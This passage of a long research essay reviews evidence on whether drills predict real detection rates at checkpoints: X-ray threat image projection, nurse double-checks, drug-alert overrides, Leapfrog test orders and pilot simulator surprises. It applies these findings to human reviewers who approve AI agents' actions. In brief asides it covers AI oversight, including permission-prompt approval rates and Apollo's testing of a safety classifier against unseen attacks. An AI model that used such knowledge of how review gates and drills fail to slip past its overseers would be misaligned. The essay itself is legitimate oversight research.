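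That is better evidence that rehearsals predict how people rank than the studies of trauma physicians or mammogram test sets. The size of the exercise must have helped, since the analysis used an average of 1,072 projected images per screener, compared with about 20 injury cases per physician. Screeners also did the exercise in the same place and under the same pressure as the covert tests.

But who was at the screen mattered less than what was in the bag. The airport graded each test for difficulty, and the odds of finding the item were about one-eighth as high in the hardest tests as in the easiest. If screeners found 90% of the items in easy tests, they would find only about half of those in the hardest. (The true effect may be smaller. Quality-control staff graded the difficulty again after each test, and an item that someone has just missed can look harder to find than it was.)

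The scores were less useful for predicting what share of real items a screener would catch. Screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones, and Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone who scores 90% on projections to catch 90% of actual threats.

The projection scores included images from before each covert test and from up to six months after it, so the analysis shows that the two kinds of score were correlated, not that one forecast the other. The analysis also lacks false-alarm rates, because the system counted rejected bags and screeners correctly reject many for large bottles or laptops left inside. A screener who sends more bags for a search will catch more weapons in both kinds of test without being better at recognising them. An airport that chose its staff by these scores might catch more weapons but also have longer queues.

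According to Buser and colleagues, an earlier American study found a correlation of 0.31 between projection scores and covert test results in one data set and none in another. The difference may be chance, because each screener takes so few covert tests that the results depend mostly on luck. By a rough calculation, the European effect would appear as a correlation of at most 0.24 between screeners' projection scores and their results in two or three covert tests. A true correlation of that size would fail to reach statistical significance about half the time in a sample of 70 people.

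The American study, *Predicting Airport Screening Officers' Visual Search Competency With a Rapid Assessment* (Mitroff, Ericson and Sharpe, 2018), focused mainly on a different rehearsal, in which officers of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) searched 72 simulated bags on a tablet. Officers who did better on the tablet were also faster and more accurate at the checkpoint. This suggests that a short exercise away from the job can be somewhat useful for ranking officers. However, Mitroff and colleagues disclosed on a poster about the work that two of the three co-owned a company that predicts screeners' performance.

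A covert test is itself a rehearsal, because the auditor carrying the gun or bomb means no harm. The European result therefore shows one rehearsal predicting a more realistic one. The auditors also carried the same categories of item as the software projected, and hid them according to the airport's own protocol, whereas a real attacker would choose the item and the hiding place to defeat the screener. Nobody has a catch rate for real attackers, partly because an airport may never learn about a weapon that got through and was never used.

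Covert tests do cover things that projection can't, such as hand searches. They also guard against complacency that projection may cause. If the weapons on the screen always turn out to be fake, a screener may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it projected nothing. Reviewers at an approval gate could similarly come to assume that alarming requests are harmless if every one turned out to be a drill.

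### Weapons that look out of place

Some projected weapons are recognizably fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate the realism of 600 images from an airport's system, with at least 12 screeners rating each image. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic. In some of these, the software had put the weapon in a physically impossible position, such as through the heel of a shoe. Others were possible but implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would leave it.

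Nearly all the flaws screeners reported were in images where the weapon lay among loose items in a tray. They found fault with 65% of these images, but only 8% of those where the weapon was inside a bag. The session began with an hour's introduction to the possible flaws, which may have made the screeners more critical than usual. When asked only whether an image looked artificial, they said yes for 14% of images.

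Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that scores probably overestimate how many real threats screeners would catch, because a badly placed weapon is easier to notice. Their data give this some support, since the weapons projected into bags that screeners missed most often at work tended to look more realistic. This may partly explain why the screeners studied by Buser and colleagues did better on projections than in covert tests. Evidently the scores still ranked people despite these flaws, perhaps because the screeners who notice a misplaced gun are also the ones who look carefully.

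Planted requests at an approval gate can have the same defect. If a fake command has an odd file name or is unrelated to the task, a reviewer can catch it without understanding why it is dangerous. An organisation could check for this with little effort by mixing planted requests with real ones and asking experienced staff to pick out the fakes.

### Why people miss what they seldom see

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported an experiment in which volunteers looked for targets in images somewhat like those at a checkpoint. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. This low-prevalence effect is a large part of the case for threat image projection, which makes weapons less rare in the images screeners see.

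When targets are rare, people seem to need more evidence before they call something a target, and to give up the search sooner. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity raised people's thresholds by about 1.8 standard deviations, while its effect on their sensitivity was indistinguishable from zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, though most real dangers are rarer than that.

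The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one improved the detection of rare targets. That remedy used short bursts in which targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they were right, but it also raised the false-alarm rate.

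Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes how Wolfe and others then tried this on newly trained airport screeners. The screeners examined five sets of bags, with weapons common in the fourth set and rare in the others. They caught a larger share of the weapons in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. A rehearsal with many planted dangers can therefore overstate the share that reviewers ordinarily catch. It can also raise that share for a while, so a measurement taken just after the rehearsal would overstate their usual performance too.

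Caruso and colleagues found that thresholds rose more when people learned the correct answer after every decision, probably because the answer was nearly always that there had been no target. Threat image projection mostly avoids this because a screener who clears a harmless bag gets no message. Most messages that mention a weapon are about one that was on the screen, which should, if anything, make weapons seem more common.

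Laboratory and checkpoint screening also differ less than the rarity of bombs suggests. Donnelly and colleagues point out that screeners look for liquids and other forbidden items too and find them fairly often, so rejecting a bag never becomes unusual. Reviewers who regularly send requests back for small faults may likewise find it easier to refuse a dangerous one.

People don't fully adjust their thresholds as soon as they are told how common targets are. In an experiment in Buser's thesis, 71 professional screeners examined X-ray images in two one-hour sessions, knowing that weapons appeared in half of the images in one session and an eighth in the other. Their thresholds in the two sessions kept diverging for about 20 minutes before settling. Reviewers in a short exercise may therefore still be using something close to their everyday threshold, while a long exercise gives them time to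 adapt to it.

The same experiment shows that d′ can mislead. It assumes that suspicion varies equally among dangerous and harmless cases, and on that assumption the screeners would have been better at recognising weapons when weapons were rare, which is hard to believe. The results make more sense if bags with weapons vary more than bags without. As a screener's threshold moves, the catch rate and false-alarm rate then follow

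z(catch rate) = constant + *s* × z(false-alarm rate),

where *s* is 1 if d′ is right. Buser estimated it at 0.65, with a 95% interval of 0.41 to 0.89.

The difference matters when forecasting a catch rate from a rehearsal. In the earlier example, a reviewer's false alarms fell from 10% to 2%, and the catch rate, calculated with d′, dropped from 80% to 53%. With *s* at 0.65, it would have dropped only to 63%. For the trauma physicians, however, the forecast would have been worse with the lower value. They would have been expected to transfer about 48% of severe cases, but they actually transferred about 22%. An organisation would do better to estimate *s* from its own reviewers than to borrow a value from another job. It could do this by running the exercise at two different prevalences, as Buser did.

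### When practice helps only with the practised target

If planted weapons make screeners more alert in general, a rehearsal improves the gate while measuring it. If they make screeners alert only to weapons like the planted ones, scores can rise while most dangerous items remain as hard to spot as before. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these happens in four experiments with university students.

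In the first experiment, students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. In one version, Becker and colleagues planted 50 extra displays among these, each with a T, and told the students afterwards where it had been. This helped the students find more of the Ts in the original 250 displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

In the second, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and Becker and colleagues varied which letter they planted. The more often they planted a letter, the more the students' detection of that letter improved. When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. (Half of the students had it the other way round.)

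The third experiment tracked 32 students' eye movements. When there was nothing to find, the students looked at roughly 17 of 24 items, about as many as they had without planted targets, but they now looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted more often. So planting redirected their search without making it more thorough, although in the other three experiments students took slightly longer to answer that no target was present.

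In the fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues planted one letter four times as often as the other. Detection of the more common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance. Planting helped even when students got no feedback, so it probably worked mainly by making the target seem more common.

A company that tested itself only on the kind of danger it drilled would have seen the eight-point gain and missed the three-point gain on other kinds. Similarly, Citibank could have planted fake payments to unknown companies every week, seen its catch rate rise, and still sent out the Revlon principal.

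Letters are a severe test of whether the benefit spreads to targets that were not planted, because Becker and colleagues chose a T and an O for having no features in common. Guns and knives have more in common, and planted weapons did help Wolfe's volunteers find other guns and knives that had not been planted. Thinking of weapons as a category might help people notice any weapon. Becker and colleagues also cite research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, although airports that buy such a system may differ in other ways. In simulated or real screening for disease, planted cases may help less than a method already in use. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image.

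An organisation can check its own drills for this fault by leaving some kinds of danger out of them and using those kinds only for occasional scoring. If scores rise only on the drilled dangers, reviewers have learned to pass the drills. Apollo did something similar when it tested Anthropic's improved classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Covert tests in the United States

American covert tests have produced far worse results than the European airport's 79%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* puts baggage screeners' miss rate as high as 95%. That figure comes from a June 2015 ABC News report that undercover Department of Homeland Security testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. In November 2017, ABC News reported on another round of tests, citing a source who put the failure rate at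 around 80%.

Chance can't account for the gap between the two countries' results. With 67 failures in 70 attempts, the true failure rate in tests of that kind was almost certainly above 85%. But the tests differed. The European figure covers only items in baggage that a screener could have seen on an X-ray image. The American teams tested the whole checkpoint, including body scanners and hand searches, and they were looking for ways to beat it. A 95% failure rate in such tests is strong evidence that the checkpoints had serious faults. It doesn't mean that checkpoints miss 95% of the knives passengers forget in their bags, or that American screeners are many times worse than European ones at reading X-rays.

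It would help to know how the same American screeners scored on projected weapons. The TSA also uses threat image projection, and sends officers for more training if their monthly results fall below a set standard. If officers were meeting that standard when undercover teams were getting through, the scores were a poor guide to checkpoint security. Outsiders can't check because, as Becker and colleagues note, the American government keeps the system's performance data secret.

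## Medication double-checks and computer alerts in hospitals

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm a high-risk drug before the patient receives it. This double-check is an approval gate, and the second nurse is the reviewer. Medication errors, unlike bombs at airports, are common enough that researchers can count them by observing hospital wards, then compare the count with what nurses do in an exercise.

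### A wrong dose and a wrong drug

Douglass and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin or midazolam, a sedative. Hospital policy required a double-check for insulin but not for midazolam. The researchers planted two errors, a wrong dose and a vial of the wrong drug, and watched whether the nurses noticed. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020) report the catch rates in a systematic review of research on double-checking.

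| Planted error | Single check | Double-check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

The result for the wrong dose could be chance, since it comes from 2 of 22 pairs against 7 of 21. The result for the wrong drug seems to come from even fewer pairs. The published odds ratio of 19.9 fits 7 of 13 pairs catching the error against 11 of 11, which would mean that only 24 of the 43 pairs were counted. Koyama and colleagues also point out that nurses may take more care with insulin than with midazolam whatever the policy, so the second nurse may not explain the whole difference. But four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which would make the second nurse look less useful than she was.

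The double-check caught every planted wrong vial but missed two-thirds of the planted wrong doses, so a hospital that planted only wrong vials would have concluded that its check was perfect. In some pairs, the second nurse made things worse by rushing a colleague or falsely reassuring one who had voiced a concern.

Results vary just as much in other planted-error studies. *Independent Double Checks* (2019), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, describes one in which pharmacy staff caught 95% of artificial errors. In another, nurses using a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, or 80% if the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. ISMP uses the 95% figure, which is close to the best result anyone has reported, to forecast that a double-check could cut an error rate from 10% to 0.5%.

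### Checking without knowing the answer

In an independent double-check, each nurse separately checks that the drug, dose and patient are right. In a primed one, the first nurse tells the second what to expect. ISMP gives the example of a nurse who holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague is then likely to see five units. Houston's firearms examiners usually worked in a similar way, because the second examiner could see the first one's conclusion.

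People who check independently can still make the same mistake. ISMP distinguishes errors that start with one person, such as a miscalculation, from errors caused by something external, such as a badly designed label. A second person seldom repeats the miscalculation but may well misread the same label. Citibank's three reviewers made the second kind of error if the bank's software or manual led them all to the same false belief.

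A trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, measured the value of an independent check more carefully than Douglass and colleagues could. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking, in random order, and the pairs had 640 chances in total to detect an error.

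| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Expected from two unrelated checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 89% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 93% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86% |

The last column is a calculation of what two equally good nurses would catch if one nurse's misses had nothing to do with the other's. Overall, the second nurse added about half the gain this simple model predicts. Some shortfall is normal, because an error that is hard for one nurse to catch is usually hard for the next.

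Experienced nurses came close to the prediction, but those early in their careers gained nothing. According to the trial report, this was partly due to social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when someone else shares the task. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. An organisation that rehearses with one reviewer at a time may therefore overestimate what the same person will catch when a colleague will check afterwards.

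### What nurses do on the ward

For a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021), trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney between April and September 2016. The observers recorded how the nurses prepared, checked and gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

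Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these doses. It described the procedure step by step and included a flow chart.

| Check performed | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Double-checking made no detectable difference to the error rate. The observers recorded 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. The rates are high because any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, except for departures in timing. About one dose in nine had an error with the potential for moderate or serious harm. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and conditions, the odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double-check, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.21. At the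 favourable end of that interval, double-checking would have cut the share of doses with an error by about a quarter.

Independent checks did better in the 2026 simulation, reducing undetected errors by about a third. The two results don't conflict, because the nurses in the simulation followed a procedure that nurses on the Sydney wards almost never used. A forecast of the wards' performance based on such a simulation would therefore have been wrong even if the ward nurses had been just as attentive and motivated. The hospital's paperwork wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since a second nurse had completed a check for 94% of the doses that needed one. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) warns that a record of a check doesn't mean the check was independent.

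Simulations can expose this gap if they leave people to check in their own way. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), hospital staff gave an opioid in an exercise with eight planted errors and hazards. They noticed or avoided a median of six, but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double-check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), all 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses' check covered the step that was wrong, but they didn't notice the error. An organisation would do well to run an exercise like these before it measures a catch rate, so that it knows which procedure it is measuring.

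The Sydney comparison also has weaknesses. Nobody assigned the checks at random, and nurses may have skipped them for doses that looked safe, which would hide a benefit. Only 231 doses in the comparison lacked a full double-check. The observers' presence may also have made everyone more careful. Because the study counted errors that remained at the end, it can't show how many the second nurse caught.

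Where double-checking was optional, nurses chose it for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error in those doses were 0.71 times the odds in unchecked doses (interval 0.54 to 0.95). Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for a check most often. The checks may have helped because a nurse who asks for one has a doubt, which gives the colleague something to look for. Or the nurses who asked may have been more careful in general. If the first explanation is right, making escalation easy might improve an approval gate more than adding a compulsory signature would.

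Double-checking was associated with fewer errors in some other ward studies. Koyama and colleagues describe a Finnish study in which observers watched 1,058 doses and the odds of an error were less than half as high with a double-check. They also describe an older trial on three geriatric wards, with more than 129,000 doses, in which the error rate was 2.1 per thousand with double-checks and 3.0 with single checks. But that trial relied partly on staff to report their own errors, and the Sydney observers recorded more than 200 times as many errors per dose. The drugs, patients and definitions differed, but most of that gap must consist of errors that nobody reported. An organisation that compares its rehearsals with its incident reports is likely to miss unreported errors too, and so to overestimate how well its gate works.

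### Why prescribers override so many warnings

Computers also check medication. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may display an alert about an allergy, a dangerous combination with another drug or an excessive dose. The doctor can change the order or override the alert. Unlike a double-check, an alert requires the doctor to review their own decision, much as Citibank's checker had to when the payment software displayed its warning.

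Doctors override most alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) covers two Saudi hospitals where the software generated 323 alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients, and staff overrode 95% of all alerts.

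The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to frequent, mostly harmless warnings. This can happen in at least two ways: people may have too many alerts at once to pick out the important ones, or they may grow used to a particular alert over time. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of both in three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts.

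The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference to acceptance.

Ancker and colleagues found little sign that people grow used to an alert. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and patients seen later in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

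Frequent dismissal may cause repeated reminders as well as result from them, because a dismissed reminder can come back at the next visit. After dismissing a reminder once, clinicians dismissed 88% of its repeats. For drug alerts, the figure was 99.9%. These repeat dismissals could be reflexive, but they could also be the sensible response of someone who has already considered the question and sees nothing new.

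In Ancker and colleagues' study, doctors accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%. Because these rates could hardly fall further, the drug alerts provided less evidence about fatigue.

Prescribers can keep paying attention to a more specific alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines a warning for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted between 60% and 66% of these alerts each year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 70% for patients with the more severe form of the trait and 61% for the others. The difference was much larger between patients who had taken such a painkiller before (40%) and those who had not (about 96%). Prescribers who clicked without reading would not have produced that pattern, although it doesn't prove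 that the overrides were safe.

In hospital interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), clinicians often blamed alert fatigue on the timing and relevance of alerts. One described dismissing an alert about a patient's resuscitation status because it appeared when they had opened the record for another purpose. A rehearsal that shows reviewers one alert at a time, with nothing else to do, would miss dismissals caused by poor timing.

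### When an override is the right decision

Whether a 95% override rate is too high depends on how many alerts point to a real danger. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department and found that 28 of them, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. A doctor who judged all of these alerts perfectly would have overridden 93% of them. The researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts may be higher for other drugs. Like the approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, an override rate doesn't show whether people are using good judgement or not paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) lists several harmless reasons for an override, including a duplicate message and a known exception.

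To find out whether overrides were justified, researchers have pharmacists or doctors compare them with the patient's record and published guidelines. Poly and colleagues collected the results by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
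| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

The range for drug interactions is nearly as wide as possible. Judges agreed well within each study that reported agreement, scoring 0.79 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the variation between studies must have other sources. Hospitals use different alerts, and each research team wrote its own criteria for an acceptable override. Many teams accepted "will monitor" as a reason, but such an override is safe only if somebody does the monitoring. An organisation that scores real approvals afterwards will need to set its criteria in advance, or the catch rate will depend on who does the scoring.

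A study that measures how often prescribers catch real dangers also has to judge the alerts they accepted. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs* (2013) covers 24,849 alerts about drug interactions in primary care. Prescribers accepted 40% of them. Reviewers examined 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate. If that share held for all the overrides, prescribers wrongly dismissed about 19% of all alerts. Their catch rate, the share of alerts about real dangers that they accepted, would then be about 68% if every accepted alert warned of a real danger (40 ÷ 59), but only about 51% if half did. The true rate could fall outside this range, because the reviewers sampled overrides only from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

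Inappropriate overrides do seem to put patients at risk. PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The great majority of the overrides were appropriate and did no harm. The researchers found seven drug-related injuries in their sample, and such injuries were more likely after an inappropriate override. In a later intensive-care study by Wong and colleagues (2018), inappropriate overrides were six times as likely as appropriate ones to be associated with a definite or potential injury, according to CRICO, an insurer of Harvard's hospitals. A hospital could therefore halve its override rate and protect hardly anyone if the additional alerts its doctors accepted were needless.

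### Dangerous orders for fictitious patients

American hospitals also test the software itself. The Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings, runs a test in which hospitals enter dangerous drug orders for fictional patients. In an early version, each hospital received ten test patients and about 50 orders, some of them potentially fatal (Leapfrog Group, 2010).

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020) explain how the test works in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. A hospital downloads the patients' details, including diagnoses and laboratory results, and enters them in its own system as if admitting the patients. A clinician who knows the system then enters the orders, most of which come from real incidents that injured or killed someone. The clinician records whether the software displays a warning or blocks the order. The hospital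 has six hours to finish and reports its own results.

The score is the percentage of correct alerts. The test also includes some harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that run out of time or whose systems raise too many alerts on these orders. Fewer than 1% of hospitals are disqualified for either reason.

The average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. The test is useful for finding faults. In 2018, hospitals' systems caught 98% of orders for drugs the patient was allergic to, but only 33% of orders that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis. The brand of software explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so a hospital had to test its own installation rather than rely on its supplier's reputation.

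Leung and colleagues (2013) compared hospitals' scores on the Leapfrog test with harm to patients, which few people who run rehearsals ever do. They examined 1,000 adult admissions at five community hospitals between October 2008 and September 2010, and counted preventable adverse drug events, meaning injuries from medication that better care would have avoided. The rate of these injuries was 43% lower for every five-point increase in score (95% interval 12% to 63%), or about four fewer injuries per 100 admissions.

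This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it rests on only five scores, one for each hospital. A hospital that sets up its software well may also have more pharmacists or better-trained nurses. Leung and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and a broader measure that also counted errors with the potential to injure a patient. If warnings prevent injuries by stopping dangerous orders, one would expect that measure to fall too.

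It is hard to believe that the effect is generally this large. The average score rose by almost 12 points between 2009 and 2018. If every five-point gain cut preventable injuries by 43%, hospitals that improved by that much would have had nearly three-quarters fewer of them. Classen and colleagues nevertheless describe medication safety problems as still unacceptably frequent. The smallest effect in Leung and colleagues' interval would mean a fall of about a quarter, which is easier to believe.

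Later research has done little to settle this. Classen and colleagues measured whether systems displayed the right warnings, not what happened to patients, and cited the 2013 result as evidence that scores matter. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) also cite it in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*. They tested a commercial set of drug warnings with everything switched on, and it scored 94%. Two of the researchers work for Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells such products. Their result shows that the software can raise most of the right warnings, but they did not link the score to injuries either.

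A hospital that scores well below 94% may have set up its software badly, or it may have switched off warnings on purpose to spare its doctors alerts they would only dismiss. The Leapfrog test can't show whether switching them off was a mistake, because it measures whether the system displays a warning, not whether clinicians heed it. The person who enters the test orders already knows they are dangerous and only has to record what appears on the screen.

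Warnings protect patients only when the system issues them and doctors heed them. Suppose one hospital's system flags 60% of dangerous orders and its doctors heed half of those warnings, so 30% of dangerous orders are stopped. A second hospital turns on every alert and flags 90%, but its doctors see so many needless alerts that they heed only a quarter of the important ones. The second hospital stops only about 23% of dangerous orders, even though it scores far better on the test.

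Pharmacists may catch some of the orders that get past both the software and the doctor, but Classen and colleagues point out that the test's scenarios come from cases in which patients were hurt despite a pharmacist's review. To test the software, doctors and pharmacists together, a hospital would have to plant fictitious patients among the real ones on an ordinary day, make sure no drugs ordered for them could leave the pharmacy, and count how many dangerous orders get past every check.

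## Pilots and other supervisors of automated systems

In hospitals, people order drugs and software warns them when something looks wrong. In an airliner, the roles are reversed for most of a flight. Automation flies the plane, and the pilots watch for the moment they have to step in. A reviewer at an approval gate has an easier job in one respect, because the agent stops and waits for an answer, while an aircraft keeps moving. But a developer who lets a coding agent run without permission prompts, and interrupts it only when something looks odd, is doing much the same work as a pilot monitoring an autopilot.

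Pilots are also among the most thoroughly rehearsed workers. They practise emergencies in simulators throughout their careers and must pass simulator checks to keep flying.

### Emergencies that follow the script

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), the NASA research psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams examined how much such practice achieves. They put 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form that training normally uses. All 18 responded correctly to every one, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in situations that training seldom includes, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

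Both halves of the study took place in a simulator, so the pilots were equally safe throughout. The difference therefore comes from how predictable the emergencies were, not from danger. A real emergency would add fear, which might make the pilots' errors worse or help them concentrate.

Although all 18 pilots passed, the failure rate among pilots in general could still be as high as about 15%. Their identical scores also don't show who coped best with the unfamiliar versions, although some presumably coped much better than others.

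Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognising an emergency, which can take many forms. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is an engine failure only has to carry out the procedure for it. Approval-gate rehearsals can have the same fault. If a bank announces a week of fraud drills, its reviewers already know that something is wrong and only have to decide which payment is fraudulent.

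### The same stall, expected and unexpected

A pilot may struggle with an unfamiliar emergency because they have never seen one like it, or because they weren't expecting an emergency at all. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) point out that Casner's team did not report checking whether their pilots were surprised. Landman's team designed an experiment in which only the second explanation, surprise, could apply.

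Twenty airline pilots each recovered from the same aerodynamic stall twice in a simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot has to push the nose down. Before one stall, the experimenters told the pilot that it would happen when the plane crossed a landmark after about three minutes. Before the other, the pilot believed that the stall exercises were over and that the next exercise was about spatial disorientation. Seconds before the landmark, an experimenter asked for a rating from a motion-sickness scale mounted low in the cockpit, and the simulator produced a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. Half of the pilots had the surprise stall first.

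The pilots followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall surprised them. They were less likely to trim the nose down and more likely to level the wings first, sometimes while the aircraft was still too slow for the controls to work properly. Lack of practice can't explain this, because each pilot had rehearsed eight recoveries in the same session, four of them from stalls, and had repeated the last one until they got it right.

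However, the pilots were looking at the sickness scale when the surprise stall began, so some of their errors may be due to distraction rather than the false expectation. The distinction hardly matters for forecasting performance at work, where problems also tend to start when people are looking at something else, but it would affect the choice of remedy. A louder warning might help a distracted pilot but do little for one who has misunderstood the situation.

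The experiment reproduced the confusion of an emergency without the fear. Pilots rated the surprise stall as more mentally demanding but no more stressful, probably because they knew they were in a simulator.

The crew of Air France flight 447 faced both an unfamiliar situation and a real threat to their lives. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after its airspeed readings briefly disagreed, probably because of ice crystals, and the autopilot disconnected. *Startle!*, a 2017 article in Vector, the magazine of New Zealand's aviation regulator, attributes the crash largely to the crew's inability to understand or cope with the inconsistency. French investigators found that the co-pilots had never trained at high altitude for unreliable airspeed readings or for flying the aircraft by hand. That fits the pattern Casner's team found in the simulator. But one crash can't show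 how much of the crew's difficulty came from the unfamiliar situation and how much from knowing that their lives were at risk.

### Practice without a script

If predictable drills prepare people only for predictable emergencies, less predictable drills should help. Several of the same Dutch researchers tested this in 2018 with another 20 airline pilots in a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them seldom flew. All the pilots practised handling the same two faults, an engine failure and a rudder failure, for about half an hour.

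Ten of them practised in the usual way. Before each new exercise, an instructor told them what would fail and how to respond. They then repeated the exercise with the same wind and timing. The other ten were told only that something would go wrong. Their exercises switched between the two faults, and the wind, the timing and often the side of the failure changed between runs.

The pilots then took an unannounced test. On take-off from an unfamiliar airport, the right engine gradually lost most of its thrust, and later in the flight the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised each fault separately but had never landed with both.

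| Outcome of the surprise test | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 | 2 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 | 4 |

Chance would produce such a large difference in successful landings only about two times in a thousand. The allocation wasn't completely random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance the groups. But two of the three were instructors and the third had extra experience with light twin-engined aircraft, and all three went to the group that did worse.

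During practice, the pilots with varied exercises had taken longer to identify faults than the others, who had often heard the answer in advance. An airline that judged the two programmes by this speed would have chosen the predictable one. The same could happen with training for an approval gate, where a manager may prefer a course whose exercises everyone completes quickly and correctly.

The benefit was also limited to the practised faults. In a separate surprise test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted from the true speed. Pilots with varied practice took an average of 118 seconds to identify this, and the others took 136. With nine usable times in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Similarly, Becker's students got better only at finding the letter that the researchers had planted.

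The pilots were tested straight after the practice, so neither result shows how long the benefit lasts. The tests were also simulations, so they show only that one kind of rehearsal prepares pilots better for a more demanding rehearsal. That is a reason to expect better performance in real emergencies, but the tests didn't measure it.

### Startle, and a technique that few pilots used

Researchers distinguish surprise, when events don't match expectations, from startle, the bodily reaction to something sudden and threatening. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*. Twenty-six professional pilots each flew eight scenarios. In one, lightning struck with a flash and loud thunder, which was startling but not very surprising in stormy weather. In another,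 the main flight display silently went black, which was surprising but not very startling. Two scenarios were uneventful.

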